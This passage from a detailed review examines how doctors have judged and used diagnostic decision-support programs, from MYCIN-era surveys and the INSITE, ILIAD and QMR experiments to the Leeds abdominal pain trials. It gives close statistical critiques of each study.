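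Both statements about accuracy in the table demand that the program never make a mistake. A doctor who wants a program to be as accurate as a specialist can still reject that demand, because specialists make mistakes too. The table therefore doesn't show that doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy. None of the 15 statements mentioned expert-level accuracy or testing on new patients. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, as long as it also had features such as explanation and common sense.

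The survey is good evidence that these doctors regarded explanation as a condition for using a program, but not that they would use one that gave explanations, because the study did not offer them one. Teach and Shortliffe said it was clear that doctors "will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", even a very accurate one, but none of the 15 demands involved a choice between an accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them.

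The survey also did not test whether explanations would help doctors judge advice. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that programs justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, but an explanation can be persuasive even when the advice is wrong.

Half of the tutorial participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course. Their average rating across the 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and the order of the demands did not change. Teach and Shortliffe took this as a sign that doctors were serious about their demands. However, the course's 15 teachers were researchers who worked on consultation systems, and the participants may have adopted some of their priorities.

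### Later citations of the survey

Shortliffe soon used the results to argue for a programme of research. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, he and Clancey listed the six highest-rated demands under the heading "What Physicians Want". They noted that AI researchers were already working on four of them: explanation, a program's understanding of its own knowledge, automatic learning and common sense. They thought this showed how important AI was for building programs that doctors would accept.

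In the same chapter, Shortliffe and Clancey set a stricter standard for showing that doctors accept a program. They proposed seven steps of evaluation, including separate steps for whether doctors return to a program when its use is optional, whether they follow its advice, and whether patients benefit. A questionnaire about imagined programs does not meet any of these three steps. Shortliffe and Clancey knew of no program that had passed all seven, and wrote that researchers had assessed most programs only on the quality of their decisions.

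In the early 1990s, Suermondt and Cooper wrote in their paper on INSITE that earlier work had "demonstrated" how much explanation matters to whether doctors accept a decision-support system. They supported this with Teach and Shortliffe's survey, which had not measured that effect. They also wrote that doctors had made minimal clinical use of such systems, which left few opportunities to demonstrate what made doctors use them. Their own experiment measured diagnoses, confidence and opinions, but not use in routine care. In 2016, *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging*, a paper on lung cancer, still described explanation as a key factor in the acceptance of expert systems in medicine.

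### What clinicians rank highest now

Doctors can call every demand important when they rate each one separately, but they have to prioritize when they rank them. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed 2,708 physicians across China about AI systems that prescribe drugs and asked them to rank five attributes, with 1 as the most important.

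| Attribute | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Expediency | 1.9 |
| Vetted efficacy | 2.0 |
| Explainability | 3.5 |
| Governance and stewardship | 3.7 |
| Transparency | 3.8 |

Expediency mostly meant that the system fitted into doctors' existing work (61% required this) and shortened their hours without lowering the quality of care (49%). In the Stanford survey, the demand that a program be easy to learn or use scored only 0.35. Few doctors had used such a program at the time, whereas 85% of the Chinese physicians had used medical AI.

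About 81% of the Chinese physicians said they would need at least some technical details of how developers built a model before deciding whether to adopt it. About 47% stressed that the model must explain its reasoning when its recommendation conflicts with their own opinion.

Clinicians interviewed in Britain gave explanation an even lower priority. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues spoke to 23 clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not mind whether they could understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was guaranteed to be highly accurate. An emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less", because staff already had too much to deal with. A few wanted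 explanations so that they could learn an algorithm's weaknesses.

These answers depend on a guarantee that no real program can give. A doctor whose program is sometimes wrong still needs a way to recognise its errors. The interviewers also defined explainability strictly, as a full understanding of every step from input to output. The same clinicians liked a display that coloured the parts of the ECG the algorithm had used. One said the colouring "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws", which would apply equally to a wrong conclusion.

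In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) asked 32 American clinicians, mostly nurses, to choose the five values that mattered most in clinical AI. They chose safety and performance most often, although transparency ranked fairly high. Hou and Wang then showed them four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Fifteen clinicians preferred written reasons for and against the prediction, and 12 preferred a display that highlighted influential words in the patient's notes.

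Those reasons came from GPT-4, a language model separate from the predictive model. Hou and Wang gave it the notes and the outcome and asked for the main reasons on each side. The clinicians rated this kind of explanation the most understandable and the most reasonable, but a plausible argument for a prediction may not describe how the predictive model arrived at it. Hou and Wang checked the examples for obvious errors beforehand, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation.

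Clinicians more often ask for an explanation of the individual case than for a model they can read in full. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, found that 14 of 16 articles stressed explanations given after the model produces its output, while four discussed the explainability of the model itself. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, cardiovascular professionals preferred simple bar charts as the default. Many saw value in "what-if" explanations, which show how changing the patient's data would change the prediction, but found them too complex and slow for typical use.

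A demand for explanation can also be a sign of reluctance. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a 2024 survey of German anaesthetists and internists, covered software that predicts which treatment a patient would have wanted. The doctors agreed that such tools must be explicable, but those who gave explicability a higher priority were slightly less willing to accept them (a correlation of −0.14). The link is weak, but it suggests that some doctors who ask for explanations have objections that an explanation would not remove.

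### What clinicians think of Bayesian networks

In *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021) reviewed 116 papers from 2012 to 2018 that described 111 decision-support systems built on Bayesian networks. Ease of understanding was among the main benefits that developers claimed. But in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) write that people have trouble understanding the networks despite their reputation for transparency.

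A small study at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, asked clinicians directly. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, recruited five specialists in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases. Each read ten real cases of COVID-19, together with a prediction of whether the patient needed hospital care. They saw three explanations for every case:

- a Bayesian network, drawn as a graph with probabilities
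- a bar chart made with a method called SHAP, which shows how far each finding pushed the prediction towards hospital or home
- a decision tree made with a method called AraucanaXAI, which a reader can turn into if-then rules

The bar chart and the tree explained a separate black-box model. Overall, the clinicians rated the network lowest, both for how easily they understood it and for how much it helped them decide. They rated the bar chart highest. In a thesis on the same study, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, Orłowska (2024) reports that the emergency doctors found all three explanations about equally helpful, so the network's low helpfulness score came mainly from the infectious disease specialists. One emergency doctor said the plain table of patient data was easier to follow than the network's "buttons, lines, arrows".

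SHAP's bar chart, like the table in GLADYS, lists the patient's findings with contributions that add up to the result. The ratings are therefore evidence against showing clinicians the graph itself, but not against probabilistic reasoning in general. A summary of the evidence for and against, like the one INSITE produced, might have been rated higher. Bergomi and colleagues also suggest that the recorded training video may not have prepared the clinicians well enough to read the network.

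Even a clear display would leave many obstacles to adoption. Kyrimi and colleagues found six groups of barriers in the papers they reviewed: inadequate data, clinicians' resistance to new technology, models that lack credibility with clinicians, no demonstrated effect on care, poor predictive performance, and no evidence that a model works for other patients. Developers proposed remedies such as making systems interpretable, involving clinicians in development, and testing models in new places. But they seldom discussed barriers, and even more rarely matched a remedy to one.

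The review records what developers wrote, so "resistance" is their account of clinicians' behaviour. Clinicians might call the same behaviour a reasonable response to a model that nobody has tested in their hospital. Kyrimi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may use Bayesian networks without publishing that they do.

People asked for their own views often mention practical obstacles. *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, a 2026 survey, covered programs that use Bayesian methods to calculate drug doses for individual patients. Of 157 respondents, 65% said the licence cost too much, half reported a lack of support from their institution's management, and half said the software could not connect to electronic health records.

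### Stated wishes and behaviour

Some of these opinions match what clinicians do. The British clinicians called current ECG software inaccurate, and several said their teachers had told them to ignore its readings. Most did not trust it, and the few who used it did so mainly to compare its reading with their own. In Pavia, two clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and they often skipped the network that the group rated lowest. Most of the Chinese physicians said they would be ready to use AI for prescribing within five years. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, most physicians agreed to let an AI system choose a preventive drug after stem cell transplants, and compliance was high.

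Explanation topped the Stanford list of what doctors wanted, but MYCIN's users seldom asked for the longer summaries of its reasoning that it could give. Surveys of what doctors want also cannot measure how often they leave a program unused, which researchers had to count in the hospital trials of abdominal pain programs.

The largest mismatch in Pavia concerned wrong advice. Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew to expect some errors. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions. Orłowska's breakdown of the disagreements shows that they accepted 47 of 50 correct predictions (94%) and 39 of 50 wrong ones (78%). They could tell the two apart to some degree (*d*′ of about 0.8), but they accepted most of the wrong predictions even with three explanations in front of them.

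The study can't show that the explanations caused this, because no group saw the predictions without explanations and nobody recorded a judgement before seeing the advice. The correct predictions always came first, which may have encouraged the clinicians to trust the later ones. Some of the wrong predictions may also have been defensible, since the researchers judged them against doctors' decisions during the pandemic, and the wrongly predicted cases seemed harder to classify.

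The clinicians' earlier comments about AI were a poor guide to how critically they treated its predictions. Two of the ten had said they doubted its usefulness, yet each agreed with nine out of ten predictions. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with seven or eight.

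## Laboratory experiments with the early diagnostic programs

In the early 1990s, Suermondt and Cooper gave doctors and students the same computer advice with and without INSITE's explanations, a comparison the Pavia study lacked. However, all of the advice was right. Larger experiments in the 1990s with two other programs, ILIAD and QMR, included plenty of wrong advice but did not vary the explanations.

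### The INSITE experiment

The participants were six anaesthesia residents at the veterans' hospital in Palo Alto and seven fourth-year medical students with some clinical experience of anaesthesia. Each worked through ten written cases. Each case gave the patient's history, the operation, the time since surgery began and nine monitor readings.

Participants first assessed each case without the computer. They listed the possible diagnoses, gave their reasons and chose one of four next steps, ranging from continued monitoring to treatment. They then consulted ALARM, the belief network for anaesthetists, and answered the same questions again. They saw ALARM's probabilities for every case, and for half of the cases they could also call up INSITE's explanation of which findings had changed the probabilities and how.

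Suermondt and Cooper paired the participants by experience and the cases by difficulty, and split each pair at random, so each participant assessed five cases with explanations and five without. This gave 65 assessments under each condition. A staff anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged which diagnoses were correct.

| Result after consulting the computer | Without explanations | With explanations |
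|---|---|---|
| Participant added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a smaller share of the list | 13 | 16 |
| Confidence rose, in the anaesthetist's judgement | 19 | 31 |
| Confidence fell, in the anaesthetist's judgement | 10 | 4 |
| Participant rated ALARM's model too simple | 14 | 24 |
| Participant rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |

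The explanations mainly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses and did little to make them remove those they had already written down. Correct advice could lead people to add a wrong diagnosis because ALARM gave probabilities for several emergencies, and people don't always revise their beliefs as probability theory requires. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that participants took the changes in probability into account because the explanations made the changes understandable.

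The reported p-value for the difference between seven and one is 0.03. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The reported figure matches a calculation that counts only differences in favour of explanations. Counting equally large differences in either direction, which is more common, gives 0.06. For the difference between six and zero, the same change raises the p-value from 0.01 to 0.03.

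The evidence on confidence is weaker than the table suggests. Suermondt and Cooper also measured confidence by the participant's choice among the four options, since someone who starts treatment is presumably surer of the problem than someone who is still looking for information. On that measure, confidence rose in 24 assessments with explanations and 20 without, and fell in four of each, a difference well within the range of chance. The figures of 31 and 19 come from the anaesthetist's impression of the planned actions, and their p-value is only just below 0.05. Suermondt and Cooper do not say whether the anaesthetist knew which assessments included explanations. An anaesthetist who knew could have been influenced by expectations when rating them.

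Explanations didn't make the advice seem more helpful. Participants rated it better than "somewhat helpful" in 31 assessments with explanations and 35 without. With explanations, they more often thought ALARM's model was too simple for the case, which suggests that seeing the reasoning helped them notice what the network left out. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, although Suermondt and Cooper call it significant at p = 0.10.

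### Why the experiment could not reveal over-reliance

Before the experiment, Suermondt and Cooper checked that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten cases, so that the computer would not mislead the participants. They acknowledge that any improvement in performance therefore meant closer agreement with the program.

Explanations could have produced that agreement either by helping people check the reasoning or by making the program more convincing. The experiment could not separate these effects because it included no wrong advice.

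Suermondt and Cooper describe the explained probabilities as understandable "and therefore more credible", which suggests that the explanations persuaded people. The lower ratings of ALARM's model suggest that people were checking more critically, and people who consider a model too simple may be readier to reject its advice. Yet judged confidence rose more often with explanations. Suermondt and Cooper's first question for future research is whether explanations cause "false confidence in incorrect conclusions" or help users eliminate incorrect advice. They also ask whether clinicians would bother with explanations in practice, especially if they had to wait or pay for them.

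The small number of participants is another weakness. The statistical tests treated the 130 assessments as independent, although each participant supplied ten. The design reduces this problem, because a participant who always writes long lists would add wrong diagnoses under both conditions, but the problem remains if participants differ in how they respond to unexplained advice. Two or three participants who found bare probabilities confusing could have supplied most of the seven assessments with new wrong diagnoses, which would make the result poor evidence about other doctors. Participants also decided how long to explore each case on the computer, so they may have done better with explanations partly because they spent longer on those cases.

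### Later studies of explained belief networks

In 2020, Kyrimi and colleagues tested their explanations of the coagulopathy network with almost the same design. Sixteen clinicians assessed ten real trauma cases, first alone and then with the network's prediction. Each clinician saw explanations for half of the cases. The explanations had three levels: the findings for and against the prediction, the intermediate conditions, and the effect of each finding on each of those conditions.

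The explanations had no detectable effect on how much the clinicians said they trusted the prediction (p = 0.82). They also did not make the prediction seem more useful for confirming or revising an assessment. The clinicians planned the same actions before and after they saw the network's output. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians rated the condition as more likely when they had an explanation (p = 0.048), but explanations made no detectable difference for patients without it (p = 0.98).

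That single positive result is weak evidence that explanations have an effect. Kyrimi and colleagues made five comparisons between explained and unexplained predictions. If explanations had no effect and the five tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. It is also unclear whether the explanation improved clinicians' judgement. Clinicians moved towards a correct prediction of coagulopathy, but an explanation that raises their estimates whenever the network predicts the condition would also raise them when the network is wrong.

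The study could not test this, because clinicians had selected only cases that the network classified correctly. Kyrimi and colleagues think this may also explain the lack of effect on trust, since the predictions almost always matched what the clinicians expected. They add that the clinicians were very experienced and that emergency departments follow standard steps for injured patients, so a prediction could change little.

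Some of the clinicians' comments show that they did examine the reasoning. One asked why blood in the chest was "very important" in the first part of the explanation but only "partially supporting" in the last. Another noticed that a lactate level of 4.5 counted against the prediction and asked whether 4.6 would have counted in favour. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and a clinician has good reason to doubt a model that treats two nearly identical levels as opposite evidence. Questions like these could lead someone to reject bad advice, but the study did not include any.

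Other researchers have measured only whether people understood an explanation or liked it. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), Butz, Schulz and colleagues showed 20 people a network about a homicide and four explanations of it. The 20 came from various professions, and eight had never heard of Bayesian networks. The participants found the network itself and an explanation in the form of competing stories the easiest to understand. Thirteen of the 20 could not reach a conclusion from an earlier version of Kyrimi and colleagues' layered explanation.

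Twelve participants had no doubts about the conclusion they drew from the stories. Butz and colleagues caution that they measured people's impressions, not their understanding, so these twelve may have been wrong. They also note that the homicide example came from earlier work on the story method, which may have given that method an advantage. The network did well in this study but received low ratings in Pavia, where clinicians were comparing it with a bar chart and a decision tree.

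*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that describes each step from the findings to the conclusion. Its example uses ASIA, a small demonstration network about lung disease. An abnormal chest X-ray makes it more likely that the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. Since the patient does not have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes more likely. Unlike a table of weights, this explanation shows how the two findings combine to support the conclusion.

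Sevilla and colleagues asked 25 people who worked in computing or engineering to compare this method with a statement of only the changed probabilities and with an explanation that sorted the findings into supporting and non-supporting evidence. They did not ask anyone to make a diagnosis. After the researchers excluded four people who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it, the rest considered the new method significantly more useful for understanding the network's reasoning than the sorted list of findings.

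The explanation that participants preferred only approximated the network's reasoning. In tests on seven networks, the probabilities it implied differed from those of a standard calculation by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and it tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. Its wording is also imprecise. If the method uses natural logarithms, "strongly" can describe anything from a 2.7-fold to a 22,000-fold change in the odds. A doctor could find such an explanation clear and still overestimate how much a finding matters.

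None of these three studies shows how people respond when an explained network is wrong. The trauma study excluded such cases, and the other two did not ask participants to accept or reject advice. The Pavia study did include wrong predictions, but it had no comparison group. Few studies have tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people, and Sevilla and colleagues knew of only one earlier study devoted to doing so.

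### ILIAD and QMR

Researchers learned more about wrong advice from ILIAD and QMR (Quick Medical Reference), two commercial programs for internal medicine. A doctor entered a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results, and the program returned a ranked list of diagnoses to consider. Both covered hundreds of diseases, compared with seven possible diagnoses in the Leeds program.

ILIAD, from the University of Utah, was mainly a Bayesian diagnostic system. Warner (1992), in *The Iliad Program*, explains that it required data on how common each disease was in the clinic or hospital where it was used. After calculating the probabilities, it could search more than 6,000 questions, examination findings and laboratory tests for the one that would provide the most information for the least cost.

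The program also had rules for overlapping findings. One rule defined hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood, as either bluish skin or an arterial oxygen pressure below 60 mm Hg. If a patient had both, the program could count them as one finding, which avoids the double counting that a simple table of weights conceals. This worked only where the builders had recognised the overlap and written a rule for it.

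A doctor could select a disease on ILIAD's list and see the logic behind its probability, or alter the findings and see how the probability changed. QMR expressed the relationship between each finding and disease on five-point scales, which were rules of thumb rather than statistics. It could also compare two diseases side by side.

Both programs often missed the diagnosis in difficult cases. In a comparison published in 1994, ten expert clinicians prepared 105 difficult cases from real patients to test ILIAD, QMR and two other programs, DXplain and Meditel. The programs included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, and no program suggested half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable. Yet each program suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered.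 To benefit from such a program, a doctor had to pick out a few good suggestions from a list of mostly irrelevant ones.

### Right and wrong changes of mind

*Effects of a Decision Support System on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Users* (Elstein, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) reports a pilot study of what doctors did with such lists. Six general internists, four residents and six fourth-year students each worked through nine cases, first alone and then with ILIAD. The researchers had removed the decisive test results from the cases. Participants could list up to six diagnoses each time.

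Murphy, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *The influence of a decision support system on the differential diagnosis*, used partial data from a larger study to examine ILIAD's influence on people at three levels of training. ILIAD's list contained the correct diagnosis in 38% of cases, an accuracy about midway between that of the residents and that of the experienced internists. In over 70% of cases, consulting ILIAD did not change the position of the correct diagnosis on the participant's list.

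The most informative results are in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999). The researchers recruited 216 people at three academic medical centres that had not helped to develop ILIAD or QMR. Participants were divided equally among faculty members in internal medicine, senior residents and fourth-year students. After training on one of the programs, each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases from real patients and listed possible diagnoses before and after using the program.

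The data cover 1,935 consultations by 215 participants. The correct diagnosis appeared on participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before they consulted the program and 45.4% afterwards. The gain of 5.9 percentage points is a net figure, since participants added the correct diagnosis in some cases and dropped it in others.

| | On the list afterwards | Not on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnosis on the list before** | 647 | 117 |
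| **Correct diagnosis not on the list before** | 232 | 939 |

Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 consultations and dropped it in 117. They found it in 20% of the cases where they had missed it and abandoned it in 15% of the cases where they already had it. That 15% is a serious loss. At these rates, someone who starts with the correct diagnosis on the list in 39.5% of cases gains more than they lose, but someone who starts with it in 80% of cases would lose it in about 12 cases out of 100 and find it in only four.

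Real experts might not behave this way, because they may be better at defending a correct diagnosis. But Friedman and colleagues did find that students improved more than residents and faculty members (p = 0.048). The pilot results suggest this is partly because a program that is more accurate than residents but less accurate than experienced internists has more to offer a student. Students weren't necessarily better at judging the suggestions, since they could have gained more simply by accepting more of them.

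The 117 losses also don't directly measure over-reliance. A participant may have dropped the correct diagnosis because the program left it out or ranked it low, or because the program listed it and the participant overlooked or misunderstood it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare each change of mind with what was on the screen.

The study had no control group, so some of the gains and losses might have come from a second look at each case, since participants had to go through its details again to enter them. A fairer comparison would have included another group that reconsidered the same cases without a computer.

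Friedman and colleagues compared participants' performance before and after using a complete program. Nobody used a version of ILIAD or QMR that gave the same list without explanations, so the study did not isolate the effect of explanation. QMR, which used rules of thumb, improved a score for the quality of participants' lists by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for ILIAD, which used Bayes' theorem. This does not mean that inspectable probabilities are unhelpful, because the versions studied also differed in the number of diseases they covered (623 in QMR and 920 in ILIAD), their medical content and their functions, any of which could account for the gap.

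### When the program's information was better or worse

In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) examined how the quality of QMR's information affected its users. A group of 67 internists, 35 family doctors and six other physicians from across the United States diagnosed written cases with QMR's help. The researchers had grouped the cases by difficulty and by the likely quality of the program's information, based partly on its performance in an earlier study.

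Physicians did better on easier cases and on cases for which QMR could provide better information (p < 0.01 for both). They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when the program displayed it, and they could use a helpful suggestion even when it appeared among irrelevant ones. Berner and colleagues concluded that the program reminded physicians of diagnoses they knew but had not thought of.

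The QMR experiment is encouraging evidence that doctors can recognise a good suggestion, but it doesn't show how well they resist a bad one. The physicians gave no diagnosis before using QMR, so a wrong answer could have come from them or from the program. They also had no unaided cases for comparison. Some of the difference between their results with good and poor information may be due to the cases themselves, if cases that suit a program are also easier for doctors. Like the ILIAD experiments, this one did not compare advice with and without explanations.

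Four years later, in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues gave 70 residents two to four hours of training on QMR and two months of access to it. Each resident then listed diagnoses for four difficult cases, used QMR however they liked, and revised the list. The researchers saved the last screen the resident had looked at, which gave them 272 usable records.

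The residents held strongly to their original diagnoses. When they did change them, the change was related to whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on QMR's list. This supports the idea that people drop correct diagnoses partly because a program fails to display them prominently, but it does not show how often an explanation would have prevented this.

Residents who had already thought of the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. All four correct diagnoses were in QMR's knowledge base, and with the best use of the program each appeared among the first 20 suggestions, so a poor list could result from the way someone had used the program. The pilot study of ILIAD had found no link between the program's accuracy and the user's level of experience, but it had only 16 participants and did not compare people by whether they already had the correct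 diagnosis in mind.

If a resident's first idea affects what the program displays, the program and the resident will tend to make the same mistakes. They will disagree less often than two independent advisers would, and the program will correct fewer of the resident's errors than its overall accuracy suggests. A resident who sees their own wrong diagnosis near the top of the list may also take it as confirmation, even though the program has only processed the findings the resident chose to enter.

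## Hospital trials of Bayesian programs for abdominal pain

Participants in the ILIAD and QMR experiments diagnosed written cases. Researchers had begun testing the Leeds program on real patients in 1971, and over the next two decades they recorded operations, burst appendices and deaths as well as diagnoses. Several studies also counted how often doctors did not use the program.

### The first trials in Leeds

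The Leeds group ran the first trial of its program on a surgical unit at the city's General Infirmary between January and December 1971. The researchers entered into the program the findings that a registrar, a surgeon in the middle of training, had recorded on first seeing each patient. They withheld the output from the surgical team so that it would not influence treatment. Among 304 patients, the program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 91.8%, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

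The comparison favoured the doctors in one respect, because the senior doctor often arrived hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. But the program also had an advantage, because its builders ran the test themselves in the hospital where they worked.

Most of the difference concerned appendicitis. The program recognised 84 of the 85 patients who had it, and the senior doctors recognised 75. Among 149 patients with non-specific pain, the program wrongly suggested appendicitis in six and the senior doctors in 27. The researchers calculated that a surgeon who always followed the program would have performed six unnecessary operations and delayed no operations for appendicitis. The surgeons actually performed more than 20 unnecessary operations, and six patients with appendicitis waited over eight hours. Because the program was so much more accurate than the doctors, they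 would have done well simply to follow it, and could have added little by inspecting its reasoning.

In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks published results for 552 patients. The program was right in 91.5% of cases and the senior doctors in 81.2%. The doctors also improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and the rate of unnecessary operations dropped sharply. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels.

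If working with the program had taught surgeons how to weigh the evidence, some of the improvement should have lasted. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors benefited in the short term from constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with a computer. New junior doctors may also have replaced those who took part.

A later Leeds study moved the program to the emergency department. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) describes 1,196 patients whom doctors diagnosed using a structured case sheet before the program made its own diagnosis. The sheet itself helped the doctors, so comparing them with the program no longer showed how well doctors diagnosed on their own.

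### The eight-hospital study

The largest study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight English hospitals. It compared a baseline period before the computers arrived with a test period afterwards. By then the program ran on small desktop machines and drew on records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The study counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the one at discharge.

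| | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor recorded no diagnosis | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Appendix already burst, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decision that delayed necessary surgery by a day or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
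| Patient died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but the other changes were much too large for chance to explain. Adams and colleagues recommended wider use of the program and estimated that it could save the National Health Service more than £20 million a year in resources.

Part of the gain came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often, since a blank counted as an error. Among patients for whom the first doctor recorded a diagnosis, accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, a gain of about 14 percentage points, compared with 20 overall.

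A study of this kind also cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of the other changes introduced with it. Doctors received new forms, some received reports on their performance, and several hospitals employed a project assistant. Adams and colleagues accepted that it would be "facile" to credit the computer with the whole improvement. They thought the package had created a climate that motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work correctly.

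Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) raised another objection in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, a report for the British government's Health Technology Assessment programme. They argued that the eight hospitals had followed different protocols and designs, so Adams and colleagues had in effect pooled eight separate studies. Liu and colleagues left the work out of their review of effects on patients, which included only trials that assigned doctors or patients at random or nearly so.

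Pooling the published admission figures from three hospitals with the computer in the emergency department understates how far admissions fell. The combined admission rate fell from 55.8% to 47.4%, but the mix of hospitals also changed. Whipps Cross Hospital in London, which had the lowest rate of the three, supplied 56% of the patients in the baseline period but only 39% in the test period. With the test period's mix of hospitals, the baseline admission rate would have been 61%, so the fall was closer to 14 percentage points than to eight.

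Adams and colleagues found similar trends in diagnostic accuracy at each hospital with a baseline, so the mix of hospitals is unlikely to have produced the improvement in accuracy. Pooling data across hospitals could have exaggerated the change in other outcomes.

### Forms, computers and feedback

At four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each part of the package. They divided 112 doctors into four groups. The first had only the program's printed form, the second had the form and the computer, the third had the form and feedback about their performance, and the fourth had all three.

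The first doctor's diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone and to 64.8% with forms and the computer. Every hospital averaged at least 68% with forms, the computer and feedback. In a regression analysis, the forms and the computer had significant effects of about equal size. Adams and colleagues give no percentage for doctors who had forms and feedback but no computer, the group that would best show whether feedback could have replaced the program.

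A later reanalysis by Friedman and Wyatt, as reported by Liu and colleagues, attributed much less of the improvement to the computer. Of the 27-percentage-point improvement six months after the system's introduction, it attributed 14 points to the forms, 13 to monthly feedback and one to the computer's advice. Doctors may have needed time to benefit from the forms and feedback, in which case a calculation at six months would attribute more of the improvement to these than an average over the whole trial would. The two estimates of the computer's contribution, eight points and one, still differ widely, and neither comes from a study that assigned all the hospitals to a common design.

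A form might help because it reminds a tired junior doctor to ask where the pain began and whether it has moved. It also has a space for a diagnosis, which discourages the doctor from leaving the question to someone else. The Leeds program needed 36 items of information, so a doctor who collected them all had examined the patient thoroughly before the program ran.

The form was also the most visible part of the program, because it listed every finding the program took into account. Doctors may have benefited from seeing which findings the model used, but the form didn't show how much each finding counted or what the program concluded. A hospital could also print the form without owning the program.

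The additional gain from the computer could have come entirely from doctors copying its leading diagnosis, so it does not prove that they judged when to follow it. Across the study, that diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases in which doctors or assistants ran the program and a final diagnosis was known. If doctors who were right 56.7% of the time with forms had copied the program's answer for a random 70% of their patients, their accuracy would have risen to about 64.8%, the figure that the study found. This calculation ignores differences between the groups and the easy cases that doctors never entered.

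In the review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) concluded that much of the benefit came from structured data collection and some from feedback. He thought future work should concentrate on these rather than on the computer. He also said earlier studies were poorly designed, biased and selectively reported, and noted that hospitals by then made little use of the program.

Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist was 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer. They compared the price of a handheld computer (£70 to £450) with that of a single sheet of paper (under 50 pence) and assumed that both helped patients equally. Because a computer serves many patients but each patient needs a new sheet, the estimate greatly exaggerates the advantage of paper, although paper may still be cheaper.

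### Accuracy away from Leeds

The argument for following the program depended on its accuracy, which fell when other hospitals tried it. In the Scottish study of 6,962 cases, published later in 1989, Sutton found that doctors diagnosed 65% correctly. An amended version of the program was right in 56–62%, somewhat better than the original but still worse than the doctors. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

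That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because a less accurate program can still help doctors who recognise when it is right. But a Scottish doctor who always accepted the program's diagnosis would have done worse than one who ignored it, whereas in Leeds in 1971 such a doctor would have done better.

Liu and colleagues used the diagnostic odds ratio to compare results across 30 studies of programs and scores for appendicitis. This ratio is the odds that a tool indicates appendicitis in a patient who has it, divided by the odds that it does so in a patient who doesn't. A useless tool has a ratio of 1. In the first Leeds trial, the program flagged 84 of 85 patients with appendicitis and nine of 217 without it, a ratio of about 1,940. At Whipps Cross, it flagged 82 of 130 patients with appendicitis and 98 of 1,855 without it, a ratio of about 31.

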